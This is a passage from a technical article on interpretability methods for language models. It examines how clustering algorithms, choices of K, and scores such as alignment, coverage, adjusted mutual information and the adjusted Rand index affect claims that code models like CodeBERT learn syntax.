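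For this test they averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences. The test therefore measures whether a method places similar words near each other, but not whether it separates different uses of one word, as is needed for `<` in code. A better test for code would compare how well each kind of rescaling separates tokens that have the same spelling but different syntax tags. Dalvi and colleagues, who clustered BERT's activations without such a correction, note that taking principal components into account might give a more controlled analysis.

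### Neurons that repeat the same information

Dimensions that carry the same information can distort the distance even if all dimensions have the same scale. If r neurons respond in the same way to capital letters, a difference in capitals is counted r times in the squared distance, as if there were one such neuron with its output multiplied by √r. If 100 neurons respond to capitals and only 5 to whether a name belongs to a function, capitals count 20 times as much in the squared distance when the scales are equal.

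The three tokens in the example show the same effect. Their second and third dimensions always add up to 1, so each determines the other. The second dimension contributes 4.5 to the standardised distance of 9 between A and B, and the third contributes the same 4.5 again. Without the third dimension, A is 4.5 from both B and C, so A appeared closer to C only because the distance counted one difference twice.

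To reduce repetition among neurons, a researcher can keep one neuron from each highly correlated group or whiten the data. Rotating the data onto its principal components is not enough, because rotation doesn't change distances. It is debatable whether repetition should always be removed. If a model uses 100 neurons for a property, the property may be important to its later layers, and removing the copies discards this information.

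Hawasly and colleagues suggest that BERT stores information more redundantly than RoBERTa. In BERT, 68.3 per cent of clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 56.8 per cent in RoBERTa, and BERT had more matching clusters for nearly every part of speech. This is only indirect evidence, because it comes from counting clusters that match the same tag rather than neurons that carry the same signal. Hawasly and colleagues note that a separate study of neurons reached a similar conclusion about BERT.

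### Three algorithms step by step

Agglomerative clustering builds its tree by merging two clusters at a time. With Ward's criterion, it chooses the pair that least increases the total squared distance of tokens from their cluster centres. For clusters P and Q, with |P| and |Q| tokens and centres μ_P and μ_Q, the increase is

Δ(P, Q) = |P| |Q| / (|P| + |Q|) × ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²

With the example's original values, the merge criterion is 1 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 9 for B and C. The algorithm merges A and B first, then adds C at a value of 11. If the first dimension were divided by 10, it would merge A and C first, at a value of 0.08. The algorithm never reverses a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

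To obtain K clusters from N tokens, the researcher stops after N − K merges. The same tree also gives larger and smaller clusters. Annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters from Dalvi and colleagues' tree would still be meaningful if merged with their neighbour in the tree. The algorithm needs a lot of memory because it stores the distance between every pair of tokens, which means about 30 billion distances for 245,000 tokens. Dalvi and colleagues needed about 400 GB for 200,000 activations. They mention that other merging rules might avoid this problem, but these make their own assumptions about the structure and noise in the data.

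The Leaders algorithm shrinks the data before clustering. It takes the tokens one at a time, and the first becomes a leader. Each later token joins a leader within a chosen distance τ, or becomes a new leader if there is none. The algorithm then replaces each group with its average, and agglomerative clustering merges the averages. Memory therefore grows with the square of the number of averages instead of the square of the number of tokens.

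The first pass does not minimise an overall quantity, and its result depends on the order of the tokens. For example, if three tokens lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, τ = 1.2 and the token at 0 comes first, the token at 1 joins it and the token at 2 becomes a new leader. If the token at 1 comes first, both others join it. However, if the second stage counts each average once, a thousand nearly identical semicolons count no more than one isolated token, which might reduce the dominance of frequent tokens.

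K-Means tries to minimise the total squared distance between tokens and their centres directly:

J = Σₖ Σ_{x in cluster k} ‖x − μₖ‖²

Assigning every token to its nearest centre μₖ can't increase J, and neither can moving each centre to the average of its tokens. The algorithm may still stop at a poor solution, so researchers run it from several random starts (Hawasly and colleagues used ten) and keep the result with the lowest J. K-Means computes distances only between tokens and centres. For Sharma and colleagues' 310,000 tokens and 350 clusters, that is about 109 million distances per round, compared with 48 billion for all pairs of tokens.

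Ward's criterion and K-Means both work with sums of squared Euclidean distances, so switching between them does nothing about oversized dimensions.

### Comparing the algorithms on English text

Hawasly and colleagues compared the three algorithms on BERT models that they had fine-tuned to tag English words. They made 600 clusters with each algorithm and measured alignment and coverage at the 95 per cent threshold they had used to test frequency filtering. The table gives the results for the last layer. For these results, K-Means and agglomerative clustering received the same 222,000 to 245,000 words. The grammatical categories in the second row describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

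| Kind of tag | Agglomerative: alignment | K-Means: alignment | Agglomerative: coverage | K-Means: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Grammatical categories | 67.2% | 70.5% | 22.6% | 23.6% |
| Semantic tags | 46.8% | 58.8% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

The Leaders algorithm gave the same results as agglomerative clustering here, since a sample of this size needed no shrinking.

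K-Means did at least as well as agglomerative clustering on every score. On parts of speech, many more of its clusters aligned with a tag, but they covered the same number of tags, as coverage stayed at 60.0 per cent. If the percentages refer to all 600 clusters, K-Means produced about 361 aligned clusters and agglomerative clustering about 287. The difference may come partly from cluster size, because a very large cluster is less likely to reach 95 per cent agreement. Agglomerative clustering produced more small and very large clusters, while most of the K-Means clusters were of medium size. The advantage of K-Means is more convincing on semantic tags, where it also matched more of the tags.

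The savings in memory are much larger. For parts of speech, K-Means used 13.6 GB for 906,000 words, while agglomerative clustering used 450 GB for 245,000. K-Means took about 9 hours of processor time and agglomerative clustering almost 14. If memory use grows with the square of the number of tokens, agglomerative clustering of the 310,000 tokens in the main study on code would need about 720 GB. The Leaders algorithm could process all 906,000 words, but it used 421 GB because Hawasly and colleagues chose τ to leave as many averages as their 500 GB limit allowed.

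With the full data, K-Means did better than Leaders in most comparisons. The main exception was alignment with grammatical categories, where Leaders reached 79.0 per cent in layer 10 and K-Means reached 75.2, with a similar gap in layer 11. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that Leaders may benefit from the nested structure of these categories. Syntax trees in code are also nested, so Leaders would be worth trying on code models.

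Fine-tuning on the same tags may have favoured K-Means, because it pulls words with the same tag together in the upper layers and may form the compact groups that suit the algorithm. Activations from a model without this training may be less neatly grouped. Sharma and colleagues adopted K-Means for code partly because of this comparison. They ran agglomerative clustering only on smaller subsets and do not report how the quality of its clusters compared with K-Means. The choice of algorithm for code therefore rests mostly on memory requirements and on evidence from English.

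### The shape of clusters

K-Means works best when groups are round, similar in spread and well separated. It can fail badly on long, thin groups. For example, 24 tokens might lie in two rows of 12, one of variable names and one of method names, with neighbours in a row 1 apart and the rows 3 apart. Splitting the tokens by row gives J = 286. Cutting both rows in half, then joining the two left halves and the two right halves, gives J = 124. Because K-Means seeks a low J, it favours the second split, which mixes variables with methods in both clusters. Ward's criterion also mixes them. Once the tokens are in blocks of four neighbours, joining two adjacent blocks in the same row raises J by 32, while joining two blocks directly opposite each other raises it by 18.

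Single linkage, which always merges the two clusters with the closest pair of tokens, would recover both rows. However, a few stray tokens between the rows could bridge the gap and cause it to merge the rows too early.

Dalvi and colleagues found signs that real clusters are not round. After building their tree for BERT, they tried to assign new words to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this was inaccurate. They thought this was because the clusters were "non-spherical and irregularly shaped". A logistic regression classifier, trained to predict a word's cluster from its activation, did better, with a precision of 75 per cent, though they don't report a figure for the nearest-centre rule.

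Logistic regression and the nearest-centre rule both draw flat boundaries between clusters. The nearest-centre rule always puts the boundary halfway between two centres and at right angles to the line joining them, whereas logistic regression can shift and tilt it. Since logistic regression succeeds, the clusters may differ mainly in width and orientation, and need not have curved or tangled edges. K-Means uses the nearest-centre rule, so it would still misplace the boundaries between such clusters.

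We can't detect this problem by repeating the test on K-Means clusters. When K-Means finishes, each cluster consists of the tokens nearest to its centre, so the nearest-centre rule reproduces the clusters perfectly whatever the shape of the data. A researcher could instead compare K-Means with single linkage on a small sample, or check how much wider each cluster is in its longest direction than in the others.

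The activations may also form no separate groups. If the uses of a token vary gradually, K-Means will still divide them into clusters, and the boundaries may be arbitrary. Ethayarajh argued that BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 do not give each word one of a fixed set of senses, because even words with few senses, such as "the" and "of", had some of the most varied activations. Timkey and van Schijndel's results weaken this argument, because dimensions with large values had exaggerated the variation between uses of the same word. Common tokens such as `(`, which appear in many kinds of context, may still not form separate groups.

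### Learned codebooks

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* changes the space in which the clustering takes place. Its encoder turns each activation h into a new vector z, mostly by a linear transformation with a small nonlinear correction. Once the method has matched z to the nearest reference vector in the codebook, a decoder tries to rebuild h from that reference vector alone. Training minimises

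‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and e is the chosen reference vector. The second term keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook. During training, each reference vector moves gradually towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. The method restarts any reference vectors that have gone unused for some time.

If the encoder and decoder left their inputs unchanged, minimising the first term would be equivalent to K-Means. The codebook is therefore close to K-Means in a learned space. The nonlinear correction lets cluster boundaries curve in the original space, so concepts need not be round there, but each token still belongs to only one concept. The reconstruction error is a sum of squares over the original dimensions, so massive activations could dominate training as they do K-Means, unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

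The tests used English film reviews, news and online comments, not code. With activations from a Qwen model, the codebook's memory use rose only from 1.9 to 2.5 GB as the data grew from 10,000 to 500,000 tokens, while that of K-Means rose from 1.8 to 17.5 GB. Agglomerative clustering used 229 GB at 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples. The codebook and K-Means had similar running times, about 9 and 7 minutes for the largest sample. Much of the codebook's memory advantage comes from processing the data in small batches, which some versions of K-Means can also do.

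The quality comparison may also have put K-Means at a disadvantage in the tests of whether concepts affect predictions. Standard K-Means forms its clusters by Euclidean distance, but the experiments used cosine similarity to assign new tokens to them. The two measures can give different nearest neighbours, as the example with A, B and C shows, so some tokens may have ended up in the wrong cluster.

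### Several features for one token

Sparse autoencoders, which can give one token several features, approximate an activation x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is the learned direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature for this token, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation while forcing most of the strengths to be zero. K-Means approximates x by a single cluster centre, without scaling it.

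In `return max(a, b);`, one feature might respond to the function name `max` as a mathematical function, another as a name that the program calls, and a third as code inside a return statement. K-Means puts each token in one cluster, so it must group this `max` either with `abs` and `floor` or with other tokens from return statements. A token can be described in only 400 ways with 400 clusters, but in more than 10 million ways with 400 features if three are active at a time.

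This flexibility makes the results harder to summarise. A researcher can list the tokens in a cluster and compare them with a syntax tag. With features, which overlap and vary in strength, the researcher must also decide how strongly a feature has to respond for a token to count as an example. The number of features and the number active at once affect the result, much as K does in clustering. Sparse autoencoders are also sensitive to oversized dimensions, since they too minimise a squared error.

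*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* compares its codebook with sparse autoencoders on a Qwen model and the same English tasks. It groups tokens by their single strongest autoencoder feature and treats each group as a concept. This produced between 601 and 1,834 concepts per task, compared with about 400 from the codebook. Between 20 and 38 per cent of the autoencoder's concepts appeared in the test data, compared with 74 to 89 per cent of the codebook's.

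The setup of the comparison partly explains the difference. The autoencoder was trained in advance, whereas the codebook learned from each task's own data. More importantly, keeping only the strongest feature turns the autoencoder into a kind of clustering and discards its main advantage. For `max`, the comparison would keep the mathematical feature or the one for return statements, but not both. A fair test on code would keep every active feature and check whether the combination distinguishes uses of a token that K-Means puts in one cluster, such as `<` as a comparison operator and in a generic type.

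## Choosing the number of clusters

K-Means requires the number of clusters, K, before it starts, and agglomerative clustering needs K to determine where to cut the tree. The table lists the values of K used in the main studies.

| Study | Text | Tokens | K | Average tokens per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Code | 310,000 | 350 | 886 |
| Hawasly and colleagues, parts of speech | English | 245,000 to 906,000 | 600 | 408 to 1,510 |
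| Dalvi and colleagues | English | 210,000 | 1,000 | 210 |

All three teams set K by judgement. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard criteria, the elbow and the silhouette, on BERT and found the results unreliable. Hawasly and colleagues repeated this finding and chose 600 clusters, citing the earlier work for a satisfactory range of 600 to 1,000. For code, Sharma and colleagues considered the elbow method but found no well-defined bend across layers, so they set K "empirically". *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400 clusters for English words, with at most 20 occurrences of each word.

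Hawasly and colleagues point out that a model may divide one grammatical tag into several groups, such as adverbs of time, manner and place. The number of clusters, K, therefore need not equal the number of tags. K is hard to choose because a coarse grouping and a fine one can both be correct.

### An example with two correct answers

Suppose eight tokens have activations that lie on a line:

| Token | `==` | `!=` | `<` | `>` | `sin` | `cos` | `floor` | `ceil` |
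|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 25 |

With K = 2, K-Means separates comparison operators from mathematical functions. With K = 4, it separates equality tests, order tests, trigonometric functions and rounding functions. Both results are sensible, and the four small groups are nested inside the two large ones. The next table gives the scores of four criteria for these tokens.

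| K | J (elbow) | Average silhouette | Variance ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 | none | none | −0.44 |
| 2 | 34 | 0.85 | 141 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.79 | 113 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 555 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 416 | 2.55 |

### The elbow

The elbow method plots J, the total squared distance of tokens from their cluster centres, against the number of clusters, K. The lowest possible J falls as K grows, because adding a centre never leaves a token farther from its nearest centre. The researcher looks for the value of K after which J falls much more slowly.

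In the example, J drops from 834 to 34 at K = 2, which produces a sharp bend on a chart with a linear scale. The later drop from 34 to 2 takes up only 4 per cent of that chart's height. On a logarithmic scale, the two drops look similar because the first divides J by about 25 and the second by 17. The choice between two clusters and four therefore depends on the chart's scale.

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, showed that the elbow curve looks much the same for data with clear clusters and for data with none. He also tested eight formulas meant to find the bend automatically. On data generated from 25 groups, they returned anything from 3 to 38 clusters, and none returned 25. Some answers changed when he extended the range of K. For three overlapping groups, Kneedle, a popular formula, gave 3 clusters when the largest K was 10 and 5 clusters when the largest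 K was 25.

The bend is even harder to see when there are many dimensions. In the earlier example, all 768 dimensions contain random noise, and one of them also separates names from operators by six standard deviations. The noise contributes 768 to the average squared distance from the overall centre, and the separation contributes 9. Finding the two correct groups therefore lowers J by only 1.2 per cent, although the groups hardly overlap.

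Schubert gives an estimate from earlier statistical work that J falls in proportion to K^(−2/d) for data without groups in d dimensions. Doubling K would then halve J in two dimensions but lower it by only about 0.2 per cent in 768. Activations usually vary mainly in far fewer than 768 directions, so their curves will lie between these two cases. This could explain the smooth curves that Sharma and colleagues saw. Nested concepts could also produce such curves by adding many small bends at different values of K.

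### The silhouette and the variance ratio

The silhouette of a token compares its average distance a to the other tokens in its cluster with its average distance b to the tokens of the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 2 and b is 3, the silhouette is (3 − 2) / 3 = 0.33. Values near 1 mean that the token fits its cluster well, and negative values mean that it is closer to another cluster. The researcher averages the silhouette over all tokens for each K and chooses the K with the highest average.

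For the eight tokens, the average silhouette is highest at K = 2, because the two large groups are much further apart than the pairs inside them. Splitting them into four lowers b, the distance to the nearest other cluster, much more than it lowers a, the distance within a cluster. Schubert saw a similar effect with his 25 groups, where the silhouette was highest at 21 clusters because keeping touching groups together raised it. A researcher who chose K by the silhouette could miss fine distinctions, such as the one between `<` as a comparison and `<` in a generic type.

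High dimensions also make the silhouette less reliable for choosing K. In the case with 768 dimensions of noise, two tokens of the same kind are about 39.2 apart and two tokens of different kinds about 39.6. The silhouette is then only about 0.01, whereas it would be about 0.8 if the researcher measured distance only along the dimension that separates the kinds. When all scores are this close to zero, chance variation in the sample can determine which K has the highest average.

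The variance ratio, another long-established criterion, divides the variation between clusters by the variation within them and adjusts both for K:

VR(K) = [(J(1) − J(K)) / (K − 1)] / [J(K) / (N − K)]

N is the number of tokens. In the example the ratio is highest at K = 4, which differs from the silhouette's result on the same eight tokens. The ratio also gave the correct number of clusters for Schubert's 25 groups. However, it is undefined at K = 1, so it can't show that the data have no groups. Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, applied it to structureless ten-dimensional data, and it gave two clusters in all 50 trials.

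### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed a criterion that compares the data with structureless data. The researcher draws random points from a box as wide as the real data in every dimension, clusters them in the same way, and repeats this many times. The gap is

Gap(K) = average of log J(K) for the random data − log J(K) for the real data

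A large gap means the real tokens form tighter clusters than random points would. The usual rule is to choose the smallest K whose gap is at least the gap at K + 1 minus an allowance for random error.

In the example, a single set of eight evenly spaced points from 0 to 25 can replace the random sets. At K = 2, J is 127.6 for these points and 34 for the tokens, so the gap is log(127.6 / 34) = 1.32. The gap falls to 1.16 at K = 3, so the rule selects two clusters. Choosing the largest gap instead would give four or five clusters, which tie.

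The result also depends on the shape of the random data. If two dimensions of the activations rise and fall together, the tokens fill only a narrow diagonal strip of the box that the random points fill, so they look clustered by comparison even if the strip contains no separate groups. In simulations by Tibshirani and Walther with two long, thin groups, the ordinary gap statistic always gave between three and seven clusters. When they lined the box up with the principal components of the data, it correctly gave two clusters in all 50 trials. When the two groups were closer together, this version gave one cluster every time.

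Tibshirani and Walther also simulated three groups in 1,000 dimensions, which is closer to the size of an activation. The gap statistic gave three clusters in only 8 of 50 trials and usually gave one, though the data had just 99 points, far fewer than a study of activations would have. On structureless data, it correctly gave one cluster in 49 of 50 trials in their simulations, but in Schubert's test it gave 14 or 21, depending on the range of K, and the answers changed with the random seed.

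### Prediction strength

To measure prediction strength, Tibshirani and Walther divide the data into a training half and a test half and cluster each into K groups. They then assign the test tokens to the nearest training centres and check whether tokens that share a test cluster still end up together:

ps(K) = the lowest value, over all test clusters, of (pairs that stay together) / (all pairs in the cluster)

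They average this score over several random divisions and choose the largest K that scores at least 0.8 to 0.9. This threshold is strict, since a cluster of ten tokens scores exactly 0.8 when one token is assigned to a different cluster.

Suppose each half of the data contains one occurrence of each of the eight tokens, at the positions in the table. With K = 2 or K = 4, both halves give the same clusters and the score is 1. With K = 3, K-Means can lower J to 18 by splitting either the operators or the functions. If it splits the operators in the test half and the functions in the training half, only two of the six pairs in the test cluster of four functions stay together, so the score is 0.33. The score returns to 1 at K = 4, so a researcher who stopped at the first low score would miss the finer grouping.

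A proof by Tibshirani and Walther gives a reason to expect low scores when K is too large. If the groups are round and well separated, the score approaches 1 at the true K as the sample grows, but at most two thirds at any larger K. The score is lower because a round group has no natural dividing line, so K-Means splits it in a different direction in each half of the data.

Prediction strength found the correct number of clusters in all 50 trials with 1,000 dimensions, where the gap statistic did poorly. But the signal in that test was strong, since each group differed from the next by two standard deviations in 100 of the dimensions. With four overlapping groups in two dimensions, prediction strength found the correct number in one of 50 trials and chose a single cluster in 35. None of these simulations had more than four groups, so they provide little evidence about choosing a K in the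 hundreds.

Using the lowest cluster score becomes a serious problem at K = 350, because even if each cluster independently had a 99 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, all 350 would reach it only 3 per cent of the time. K-Means may also stop at different solutions in the two halves simply because it starts from random centres. Reporting every cluster's score and keeping the clusters that pass would be more informative. For code, the two halves should contain different contest problems. Otherwise, names from one problem description could form the same cluster in both halves and raise the score.

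### Too few and too many clusters

Dalvi and colleagues chose K based on the sizes of the clusters. They took many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens as a sign that K was too small, and many clusters with fewer than five word types (distinct spellings) as a sign that it was too large. In code, too small a K might put comparison operators, arithmetic operators and brackets in one cluster, while too large a K might produce six clusters that contain only the loop variable `i`, with no visible difference in how it is used.

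No cluster in their data could break both limits, because they had removed every word that occurred more than ten times. A cluster with four word types could therefore have at most 40 tokens. Sharma and colleagues kept code tokens that occurred up to 15,000 times. A cluster containing only 5,000 occurrences of `i` would be too large by the first limit and too narrow by the second, so under the rule, K would have to be both raised and lowered.

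The lower limit is also wrong for many concepts in code. Java has only three access modifiers, so a perfect cluster of them would count as too narrow. Sharma and colleagues give "Method Invocation Operator" as an example of a good label, for a cluster that contains only `.`. They say they adapted the earlier procedure, but the only size limit they report is the cutoff of about 15,000 tokens for discarding very large clusters. Their average of 886 tokens per cluster is close to the upper limit for English. To match the earlier average of 210, they would have needed almost 1,500 clusters.

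One clustering can also have too few clusters in one region and too many in another. K-Means places its centres where they reduce J most, which favours splitting large groups. Suppose a common token has 10,000 occurrences that vary smoothly, with a standard deviation of 1 in the direction where they vary most. Cutting this group in half lowers J by about 6,400. Separating two rare concepts with 20 tokens each, whose centres are 10 apart, lowers J by only 1,000. Splitting the common token therefore reduces J more, even though only the rare concepts have a natural division between them. Raising K may eventually separate the rare concepts, but only after it has split the common token into several meaningless clusters.

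Very unequal groups can also make a small number of clusters look more natural than it is. An earlier paper reported that language models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-analysed this result, and every selection method it tried gave more than two clusters. A language model that labelled the metaphors from their text alone found one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones. This work clustered whole answers, not tokens, but token frequencies in code also have a long tail.

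### Why purity can't choose K

One could choose the K whose clusters best match the parser's tags. A simple measure of this match is purity, the fraction of all tokens that carry the most common tag in their cluster.

Splitting a cluster can never lower purity. If 60 of 100 tokens are operators and a split puts 35 of them in one part and 25 in the other, the most common tags in the two parts together account for at least 60 tokens. K-Means does not just split its old clusters when K rises, so purity may sometimes fall, but it tends to increase. When every token has its own cluster, purity is perfect, but the clusters contain no information about how the model groups tokens.

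Alignment counts the clusters that pass a threshold, not individual tokens, so splitting a cluster can lower it. But very small clusters still pass more easily. Suppose 60 per cent of tokens have one tag and 40 per cent another, and clusters are formed at random. At a threshold of 90 per cent, about 52 per cent of clusters with two tokens would align, compared with 5 per cent of clusters with ten tokens and practically none with 100. Coverage doesn't correct for this, because it also reaches 100 per cent when every token is in its own cluster. Hawasly and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only clusters with more than five word types, but in code this would exclude the access modifiers.

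Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, corrects for chance:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

The term I measures how much knowing a token's cluster reduces uncertainty about its tag, and E is the average of I for random clusters of the same sizes. H is the average of the clusters' entropy and the tags' entropy, where entropy measures variety. AMI is 1 when the clusters match the tags perfectly and about 0 for random clusters. The table gives the AMI for the eight tokens, first with two tags (operator and function) and then with four (equality, order, trigonometry and rounding).

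| K | Purity, two tags | AMI, two tags | AMI, four tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Purity can't distinguish K = 2 from K = 8, while AMI falls to 0 when every token is its own cluster. But AMI is highest at the K that matches the chosen tags' level of detail. When Dalvi and colleagues merged English parts of speech into nine broad tags, the share of aligned clusters rose from 30 to 50 per cent, although the clusters had not changed.

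### Reporting several values of K

Since several values of K can be right, a study should report its main results for a range of them. For code, the range might be 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The researcher can compute the activations once and reuse them for each K. One round of K-Means for all six values takes about nine times as many distance calculations as a round at K = 350, which is feasible for 310,000 tokens. At each K, the study should also report the score for random clusters of the same sizes. If the match with syntax declines in deeper layers at K = 100 but not at K = 1,600, the decline applies only to broad groups.

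*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) clusters activations from natural-language text with every K from 2 to 35 and uses AMI to compare the results with sets of 4, 7 and 28 emotion labels. For each set, it records the smallest K that scores close to the highest AMI. The sweep covers only the layer of each model that best matched the 28 labels, so the scores may be higher than in a typical layer.

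With a tree, the researcher can examine several levels of detail without clustering again, cutting it at 100, 400 and 1,600 clusters to see which small groups join, as with the neighbouring clusters of percentages and sums of money in BERT. A full tree of 310,000 tokens needs too much memory, but K-Means could first reduce the tokens to 3,000 centres. Agglomerative clustering of the centres, weighted by the number of tokens in each, would then need only about 4.5 million distances.

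The researcher can also test each split in the tree separately. Tibshirani and Walther did this with gene activity in 85 breast cancer patients. When they cut the whole tree into two, three or four groups, prediction strength was at most 0.53, which suggested no reliable groups. They then used K-Means to test pairs of the four known tumour types. One pair scored only 0.59, but another scored 0.92, a clear division that could not be seen from a single score for the whole tree. In code, equality and order operators might separate just as clearly in a model whose function names form no distinct groups.

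If a study needs one main value of K, the researchers should choose it before comparing any clusters with the labels. Suppose chance alone makes the alignment score vary across values of K with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of ten values would then score about 3 points above the average even if K made no real difference. Choosing K on one set of contest problems and reporting the scores on another would also avoid this bias.

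Sharma and colleagues tried different values of K in preliminary runs of about six hours each, but left these runs out of the reported experiments. They don't say which values they tried or whether they had already seen the syntax scores when they chose 350. As of October 2026, no published study of code models appears to include a sweep over K. It is therefore unknown whether `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow` would still form their own cluster at K = 100 or would merge with other function names.

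## Testing clusters against known syntax

The first outside check on a cluster is to compare it with the parser's syntax tags. Sharma and colleagues did this for clusters from the final layers of their three models, and in CodeBERT about 95 per cent of the clusters matched a tag. This result alone does not show that the model has learned grammar, because the spelling of a token in code often determines its tag, so clusters that follow only spelling would also match well.

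### Rebuilding a published score

For a cluster C and a tag T, the match is the share of the cluster's tokens that carry the tag:

m(C, T) = |C ∩ T| / |C|

A cluster is aligned if its match with at least one tag reaches a threshold θ. A tag is covered if at least one cluster reaches the threshold for it. The combined score is the average of the two shares:

alignment = aligned clusters / all clusters

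coverage = covered tags / all tags

score = (alignment + coverage) / 2

Hawasly and colleagues introduced this average to compare clustering algorithms on models they had fine-tuned on the same tags. Sharma and colleagues instead use it to describe what a model has learned.

In CodeBERT before fine-tuning, 332 of the 350 clusters match a tag at the 85 per cent threshold, so alignment is 332 / 350 = 0.949. Coverage is 50 per cent. The score is the mean of the two, (0.949 + 0.500) / 2 = 0.724, as published. At the 90 per cent threshold, 328 clusters match and the score is 0.719.

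Coverage is a weaker measure than it sounds, because a match depends only on what share of a cluster's tokens have the tag. If a tag has 5,000 tokens and one cluster consists of 50 of them, the tag counts as covered, even if the other 4,950 are scattered over clusters that match no tag.

### What the average hides

The 332 aligned clusters share only 36 tags, an average of about nine clusters per tag. The distribution may be very uneven, but the published tables don't break the clusters down by tag. At the extreme, 35 tags could have one cluster each, with the other 297 clusters matching a single tag, perhaps the one for ordinary names.

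A clustering can get a respectable score even if its clusters match few syntactic tags. The published counts and percentages imply 72 tags. If all 350 clusters matched the same tag, alignment would be 1, coverage would be 1/72, and the score would be 0.507. DeepSeek-Coder's clusters match 21 tags, but its score is only slightly higher, at 0.553. It is therefore better to read alignment and coverage separately, and to pay more attention to the number of tags matched.

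### Spelling determines most tags

The line `if (count < limit) return count;` has nine tokens but eight different spellings, since `count` occurs twice. Suppose we group tokens by spelling. Every group then contains only one tag, and every tag has a group, so alignment and coverage are both 100 per cent. The score is a perfect 1.0, although no language model was involved.

This works because Tree-sitter normally uses the text of a keyword, operator or bracket as its type, so the type of `return` is `return`. Names and literal values have more general types, but spelling reveals many of these too. A number starts with a digit, a string with a quotation mark, and a Java class name usually with a capital letter. Filtering out the most frequent tokens removes many keywords and brackets but not these spelling clues.

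Only tokens that can have several tags test whether clusters capture context, and even for these tokens the threshold can hide a failure. Tree-sitter gives `<` the same type in a comparison and in a generic type, so the tag has to include the next level of the tree to distinguish them. If `<` appears in 900 comparisons and 100 generic types, a cluster containing every `<` is 90 per cent comparisons, so it passes at the 85 and 90 per cent thresholds even though it merges the two uses.

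The tag of an English word is harder to tell from the word itself, and the scores for English are much lower. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) compared clusters from seven models with several sets of tags at a 90 per cent threshold. Among the grammatical and semantic tags, parts of speech matched the most clusters, but only about a quarter even in the best model. For two sets of syntactic tags, the highest figures were 14 and 7 per cent. CodeBERT's figure for code at the same threshold is 94 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the English figures are averages over all layers and come from 1,000 clusters per layer. Still, such a large gap is probably due more to the tags than to how well the models have learned grammar.

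### Four controls

Spelling could produce a high score by itself, so the first control measures the score from spelling alone. The researcher describes each token only by its characters, such as its first and last letters, capitals and digits, and runs K-Means on these descriptions with the same tokens and the same K of 350. A score of 0.40 would show that CodeBERT clearly adds something beyond spelling, but a score of 0.70 would mean that little of its 0.724 could be attributed to context.

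Clustering the embedding layer is a similar control, using the model's own vectors before any context enters. Comparing this layer with a later one shows how much context contributes. `max` and `floor` may already be close together in the embedding layer, and their spelling could not explain that. Sajjad and colleagues found that BERT's embedding layer already matched WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, whereas matches with parts of speech peaked in layers 8 to 10.

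A third control uses a model with the same architecture but random weights. Each layer still adds its output to its input, so a token's identity can persist to the last layer, and the clusters may follow spelling even though the network has learned nothing. Any amount by which the trained model scores higher than this control is due to training. A second version, which keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers, helps separate the information in the embeddings of single tokens from what the trained layers add using context.

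The fourth control corrects for chance, and how much this matters depends on the share of tokens that have the most common tag. If 88 per cent of the tokens left after filtering are ordinary names, a random cluster of 886 tokens, the average size in this study, would reach the 85 per cent threshold more than 99 times in 100. If only 80 per cent are names, such a cluster would almost never reach it. Sharma and colleagues do not report the share, so we can't tell which case is closer to theirs. Chance would not explain the 36 covered tags in either case.

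Adjusted mutual information is one way to make the correction. The adjusted Rand index does it by counting pairs of tokens:

ARI = (P − E) / (M − E)

P is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a tag, and E is the average of P for random clusters of the same sizes. M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a tag. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters.

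If eight names and four operators are split into six clusters of two, and no cluster contains both kinds, alignment and coverage are both 100 per cent. Six pairs share a cluster, and all six also share a tag, so P = 6. Of the 66 possible pairs, 34 share a tag, which gives E = 6 × 34 / 66 = 3.1 and M = (6 + 34) / 2 = 20. The index is only 0.17, because most pairs that share a tag are in different clusters.

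That value is low partly because the index, like adjusted mutual information, penalises every division of a tag into finer groups. With 350 clusters and 72 tags, it can't come close to 1. It is more useful for comparing a model with the spelling baseline at the same K. Neither index can replace that baseline, because groups based on spelling are far from random and would score well on both.

Sharma and colleagues report none of these four controls. They show scores by layer for CodeBERT and UniXcoder, but they don't use the embedding layer as a baseline for the later ones. Their score of 0.724 therefore shows that CodeBERT's clusters agree with the parser, but not how much of that agreement requires a language model.

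### Testing tokens with the same spelling

A more direct way to rule out spelling is to hold it constant. The researcher takes only spellings that occur with more than one tag, such as `total` as a variable and as a method, and asks whether the clusters separate these uses. For each spelling, one can measure how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the tag, and then average over spellings:

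I(cluster; tag | spelling) = Σₛ p(s) × I(cluster; tag within spelling s)

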